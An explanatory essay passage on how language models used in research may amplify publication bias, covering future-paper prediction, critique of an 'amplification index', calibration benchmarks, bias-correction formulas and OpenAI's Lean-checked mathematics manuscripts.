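A system can also learn from published papers without reviewers' scores. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose research that resembles papers published later. They used 2,823 examples based on 2024 papers from the top machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. For each example, a language model turned the published paper into the kind of plan its authors might have written beforehand, using only a research question and earlier papers they cited. The trained models then wrote proposals for 819 questions from 2025 papers.

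To score a proposal $\hat{P}$, the researchers retrieved the ten most similar 2025 papers, $\mathcal{R}_{10}(\hat{P})$, had a language model rate the match with each, and kept the highest rating:

$$\text{FAS}(\hat{P}) = \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{R}_{10}(\hat{P})} s(\hat{P}, p)$$

For the largest model, training raised this Future Alignment Score to 69.7, from 63.0 with prompting alone. Graduate students with reviewing experience also preferred the trained model's proposals to the prompted ones. Against proposals derived from real papers, the trained model won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10.

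Training on top conferences may favour conventional ideas over daring ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score "rewards mainstream or incremental research directions", because those dominate the conferences, and that an original proposal nobody takes up can score badly. The formula favours topics with many later papers. Suppose each later paper on a topic has a 2 per cent chance of closely matching a given proposal. The proposal then has an 87 per cent chance of at least one close match if the topic has 100 later papers, but only a 10 per cent chance if it has five.

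This is evidence against a simple link between prestige and striking claims. The typical paper at a prestigious conference makes a modest advance in a busy area, so a model that learns to predict such papers will propose modest advances. A request for the most famous paper of the year would select for a different kind of paper.

Conventional ideas can still be described in ambitious terms. Every proposal in this project includes a list of novelty claims, and for the largest model, training raised the list's match with later papers from 55.1 to 61.8. This score doesn't measure whether the claims became bolder. The model may have learned both the usual topics of a field and the usual way of calling them new. Since the proposals contain no findings, the project can't show whether training on accepted papers inflates effects.

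Rewarding citations would differ from rewarding acceptance, because a paper that closely resembles others in a crowded area may attract few citations, whereas a very heavily cited paper stands out from them. Older papers and papers in large fields collect more citations, so a sensible training signal would compare papers of the same age and subject. Even then, it might favour findings that fail to replicate if papers reporting them attract more citations, as they did in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample. Other work found no such link, and any claim about what a model trained on citations would write is conjecture.

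### Does a pipeline multiply publication bias?

An automated system may search the literature, write a paper and have another model review it, and each step could favour positive findings. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that the steps compound one another. The argument starts from what Chauhan calls the *null result gap*:

$$\Delta = P(\text{presented as positive} \mid \text{published}) - P(\text{true or replicable} \mid \text{published})$$

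For psychology, Chauhan assumes that 92 per cent of published hypotheses appear as successes and uses the 36 per cent replication rate from the Open Science Collaboration's 100 studies. The gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. The psychology figure depends on the sample and on counting a failed replication as a false finding. The same subtraction gives 0.41 with SCORE's figures of about 90 per cent positive claims and 49 per cent replication.

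Despite its name, the gap $\Delta$ measures how far the published record overstates its own success, which is a serious problem but a different one from missing null results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and tests never err. If journals print only the positive results, readers see 100 papers, all of them correct. The gap is zero, although 900 null results are missing.

Chauhan then assigns a multiplier to each step: 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated review. Their product, about 2.18, is a growth factor called the "amplification index". Chauhan also computes the index a second way, under the same symbol, by multiplying this product by the gap of 0.56 to get about 1.22. That would be the size of the enlarged gap, except that a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Chauhan says the index is not a probability and interprets the 1.22 as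 a sign of saturation.

Chauhan states that the multipliers are assumptions, and none comes from measuring an automated research system. The retrieval figure draws partly on a study of which results researchers wrote up and published. That selection already helped produce the gap, so counting it again in the retrieval step is questionable. The writing figure is based on the broad summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee found, and the review figure on language models' preferences for longer answers and for whichever answer comes first, so neither figure is based on a preference for positive findings.

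Chauhan shows that smaller multipliers still amplify the bias, with a product of 1.33 if each is 1.1. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index could never show that a step reduces the bias. If a system searched trial registries as well as journals and its retrieval multiplier fell to 0.6, the product would be 0.94. The index also has no term for the experiment, which is the step most likely to contradict the literature. For example, the AI Scientist's workshop paper reported a negative result because its experiment produced one.

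The harm from a factor of 2.18 depends on what it multiplies. If it multiplies the odds that a claim appears as positive, the share of positive claims would rise from 92 to 96 per cent, and the gap from 0.56 to 0.60. One pass through the system would add little because nearly all claims already appear positive. Chauhan worries more about repetition, in which systems cite one another's papers as though they were independent confirmations. That is possible, but the evidence for it is so far indirect.

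The argument is more convincing without the index. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using willpower leaves a person with less of it. A system that searched only the early literature would find many supportive studies and could propose new treatments based on them. An automated reviewer could then approve the proposal for its novelty and good citations. The error would come from missing the large 2016 replication, which found little support for the effect, and would not require any invented facts. Chauhan also cites a direct measurement of this kind of failure, in which ChatGPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers. None of the reports mentioned the problem.

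## How can a prompt ask for a reliable finding instead of a striking one?

Suppose someone wants to know whether a new drug prevents migraines and asks a language model for "the *Lancet* article announcing that the drug prevents migraines". This wording selects for a striking finding because it rules out a null result and favours the kind of results *The Lancet* prefers to print. The user can avoid both problems by leaving out the result and the journal's name, but some selection also comes from the literature and the model's training, and rewording the prompt can't remove all of it. Few experiments have compared such prompts, so most of the expected gains are inferred from statistical reasoning about selection.

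### Describing the study and leaving the result open

The user could leave out the journal and the verdict and describe the trial instead: "A randomised trial compared the drug with a placebo in 800 adults over 12 weeks. The registered outcome was the change in migraine days per month. Results:". The model could then continue with a null result. The large sample also provides some of the reliability the user may have hoped to get from the journal's name, because chance affects the estimates less in large trials.

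A large sample does not remove the selection that affects nearly all published trials. In the earlier example of a treatment that does nothing, 61 per cent of the published studies reported an effect. Enrolling more patients would make those false effects smaller, but the share of studies reporting them would stay the same.

The details in the prompt are also evidence about the result. Large trials are expensive, so a predictor may infer from a sample of 10,000 that earlier tests of the drug went well. That inference is sensible for a real trial, but it misleads a user who made up the number to get a careful answer. A sample size typical of the field avoids most of this problem.

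Asking for a registered report removes more of the selection for striking results. The journal accepts the paper before anyone knows the outcome, so acceptance doesn't depend on what the study finds. Editors still choose which questions deserve a study, and authors can still withdraw. Mentioning registered reports in the prompt also helps only if the model has learned that they contain more null results.

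### Asking for a probability

Even with no selection, the model would answer the new prompt by describing a single trial. If the drug has a 40 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit, four in ten continuations will report one. A reader who sees only one continuation can't tell how uncertain the outcome was.

The user can ask for the uncertainty: "What is the probability that this trial finds a significant reduction in migraine days? Give a range that has an 80 per cent chance of containing the observed difference." The model then doesn't have to supply a finding, as it would if asked for a paper. The question has to define the outcome precisely, since "Does the drug work?" could refer to an effect of any size or only to one that patients would notice.

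The model's estimate still depends on a selected literature, so its probabilities need testing. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested such probabilities with EDB-Bio, a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses. Each hypothesis is that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a type of cancer cell, that a type of cancer cell depends on a particular gene, or that a genetic variant shifts a human trait. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments, then gives the probability that one more experiment, whose result it has not seen, supports the hypothesis. In each field, that experiment supported half of the hypotheses.

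Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they rated the supported one higher about 75 and 74 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their probabilities were much less useful. Igoe and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if supported, 0 if not), so lower is better. Neither model did significantly better than the 0.25 that someone would score by always answering 50 per cent.

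A model can rank hypotheses well and still give them bad probabilities. Suppose it gives every supported hypothesis a 20 per cent chance and every unsupported one a 5 per cent chance. Its ranking is perfect, but if half the hypotheses are supported, its Brier score is (0.64 + 0.0025) / 2, or about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 per cent.

The two leading models tended to give probabilities that were too low, which counts against the simple theory that training on a literature full of successes makes a model rate every hypothesis too highly. But the comparison is a little unfair, because Igoe and colleagues chose the 50:50 split and the original datasets were not balanced. A low starting estimate might be reasonable outside the benchmark. Telling the models to start from 50 per cent modestly improved their probabilities but made their rankings worse.

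Training helped more. Igoe and colleagues trained an openly available model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with *strictly proper scoring rules*. These are scoring methods under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is one of them. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

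which is smallest when $p = q$. The plain difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property. If the true chance is 70 per cent, saying so would cost 0.42 on average, while claiming certainty would cost only 0.30, so training on that penalty would teach a model to exaggerate.

The best trained version, which produced its probability through a separate numerical output, had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked pairs correctly 82 per cent of the time. The versions that wrote the probability as text had slightly worse Brier scores but were better calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 30 per cent chance happened closer to 30 per cent of the time.

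Every model also changed its estimates too much in response to new evidence. When the untrained Qwen3 model answered without reasoning first, each result moved its estimate about eight times as far as the outcomes justified. Training brought these shifts close to the correct size in one of the text versions. An ordinary model is therefore likely to give too much weight to a single exciting early result in a prompt.

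This training probably would not carry over to migraine trials. When Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical version on two of the fields and tested it on the third, it retained 26 to 70 per cent of the full version's Brier performance. Its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank. They acknowledge that even the scale may have carried over only because all three fields had the same 50:50 split.

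The source of the outcomes matters as much as the scoring rule. The $-\log P$ penalty used to train language models is also strictly proper, but it rewards accurate forecasts of text. If developers trained a model on the conclusions of published abstracts, even a perfect scoring rule would only teach it to forecast what published abstracts conclude. To teach it to forecast whether treatments work, they would need the results of every trial researchers started, including unpublished ones.

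A user with an ordinary model can still use its rankings, for instance by asking which of five treatments is most likely to succeed. They can also collect past questions with known answers and adjust the model's probabilities to fit those answers. In EDB-Bio, this adjustment nearly matched the trained models' calibration, though it could not improve the ranking.

### Correcting for the missing studies

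Another option is to keep the paper format, generate many papers on the same trial and correct the count. Suppose 90 of 100 generated papers report a positive result, and journals are three times as likely to publish a positive study as a null one. Each null paper then counts three times, which gives 90 positive studies for every 30 null ones, so the corrected share is 75 per cent. If $f$ is the share of positive papers and $r$ is how many times more likely positive studies are to appear, the corrected share is

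$$p = \frac{f}{f + r(1-f)}$$

| How many times more likely positive studies are to appear | Corrected share if 90% of papers are positive | Corrected share if 95% of papers are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 75% | 86% |
| 10 | 47% | 66% |
| 30 | 23% | 39% |

The answer depends a lot on a ratio that the user probably doesn't know. Andrews and Kasy estimated it at about 3 for research on minimum wages and over 30 for experimental economics and psychology. For the same 100 papers, changing the ratio from 3 to 30 turns a likely success into a likely failure. Small errors in the model's output also matter more when the ratio is high. If the true share of positive papers is 90 per cent but the model produces 95 per cent, the corrected figure is off by 11 percentage points at a ratio of 3 and by 16 at a ratio of 30.

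If null results never appear, the correction cannot work. All 100 papers will be positive whether researchers ran 100 successful trials or 1,000 trials of which 900 failed. The number of trials run has to come from another source, such as a registry that lists trials when they begin.

The correction also assumes that the generated papers match the literature. In the simulated psychology experiments, models produced significant effects more often than the published studies did, and correcting for the journals' selection would not remove that excess. The formula can also overcorrect a probability that the model stated directly, because that probability may already account for missing studies. If a stated 75 per cent already does, applying the formula would wrongly cut it to 50.

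The corrected figure is the share of studies with positive results, which differs from the chance that the drug works. If trials are positive 80 per cent of the time for a working drug and 5 per cent of the time for a useless one, a 75 per cent chance of a positive trial means a 93 per cent chance that the drug works.

### Adding evidence of later scrutiny

A user can also add further observations to the prompt, as Hubinger and colleagues recommend. For the migraine trial, it is better to mention later scrutiny without saying whether the drug worked: "A later, independent trial of the same size agreed with this one, and both groups had committed to publishing whatever they found." Adding "Two later trials confirmed the benefit" would fix the result again, and the model would describe a successful drug whatever the truth is.

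An example shows how much this sentence could help. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and each trial has 95 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance threshold. A single trial of each drug gives 95 true positives and 45 false ones, so 68 per cent of the positive results are correct. If we keep only the drugs on which a second trial agrees with the first, about 90 true positives and 2 false ones remain, so 98 per cent are correct. Positive results also fall from 14 per cent of all results to 10 per cent of those we keep, which is the share of drugs that work.

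The improvement depends on the second trial being more likely to find a benefit if the drug works than if it doesn't. If patients in both trials could guess from side effects whether they had received the drug, both trials could be wrong in the same way. Other signs of scrutiny, such as a high citation count or the absence of a retraction, are much weaker evidence that a finding is reliable.

The added evidence must also be credible. A user can type that sentence above any trial, including one that never took place, so a model that predicts text well will give it less weight. A source label that a developer attaches during training is harder to fake, but users can't add one themselves.

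Sometimes it is simpler to ask for a later document, such as the section of a 2026 systematic review that weighs all the trials of the drug, published or not. Its reviewers have less reason to present one trial as a success, though they can weigh only the trials they find. If a model hasn't learned which drugs work, neither kind of prompt can supply that information.

### Asking for output that someone can check

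Prompts can also ask for work that can be checked, and mathematics offers the clearest case. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

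OpenAI's prompt seems to have demanded a breakthrough as bluntly as the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" did. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, quotes its instruction for open problems: "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not release its prompts, so this wording is uncertain.

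A reliable check makes that demand much safer. If researchers tested 4,000 useless drugs at the usual threshold, about 200 would appear to have an effect, and publishing only those would fill a journal with errors. If a model wrote 4,000 faulty proofs, Lean should accept none of them. Publishing only the successes therefore doesn't make a checked proof less sound, but it does make the model's success rate harder to judge. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has argued that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

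OpenAI had warned about the unchecked manuscripts, and a day after releasing them it withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi. Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

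Lean checks the formal proof, which may differ from the one people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false argument for a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The argument factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, when the correct form is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

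Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one step, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean theorem proves. They don't claim the paper's argument is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Someone also has to confirm that the formal theorem states the intended problem, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

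A check also doesn't help people who can't see the work. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it. Other people can't yet check the proof themselves.

A formal check also doesn't measure a result's importance. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A model asked for checked proofs could therefore return correct results that interest nobody, or exaggerate their importance in the introduction.

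A computer can check much less of an empirical claim. It can confirm that a trial's analysis code runs and that the reported average follows from the data, but not that the 800 patients existed, that they took the drug, or that other patients would respond the same way. Data invented by a model would pass these checks if the calculations were correct.

If researchers have tested the migraine drug, the user can ask the model to list every registered trial with its registration number, including trials without published results. The user can then look up the numbers to catch invented trials, but this won't reveal trials the model left out.

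If nobody has tested whether a drug works, the most dependable prompt requests the materials for a trial instead of a finding: "Write a trial protocol, a sample-size calculation and the analysis code." The user can run the code on simulated patients for whom the drug does nothing. At the usual 5% threshold, it should report a significant effect in about 50 of 1,000 simulated trials, and a much higher number would indicate a fault. The finding then comes from real patients instead of from what journals prefer to publish or what the model tends to write. Researchers can still introduce selection later if they try several versions of the analysis on the real data and report the most favourable.
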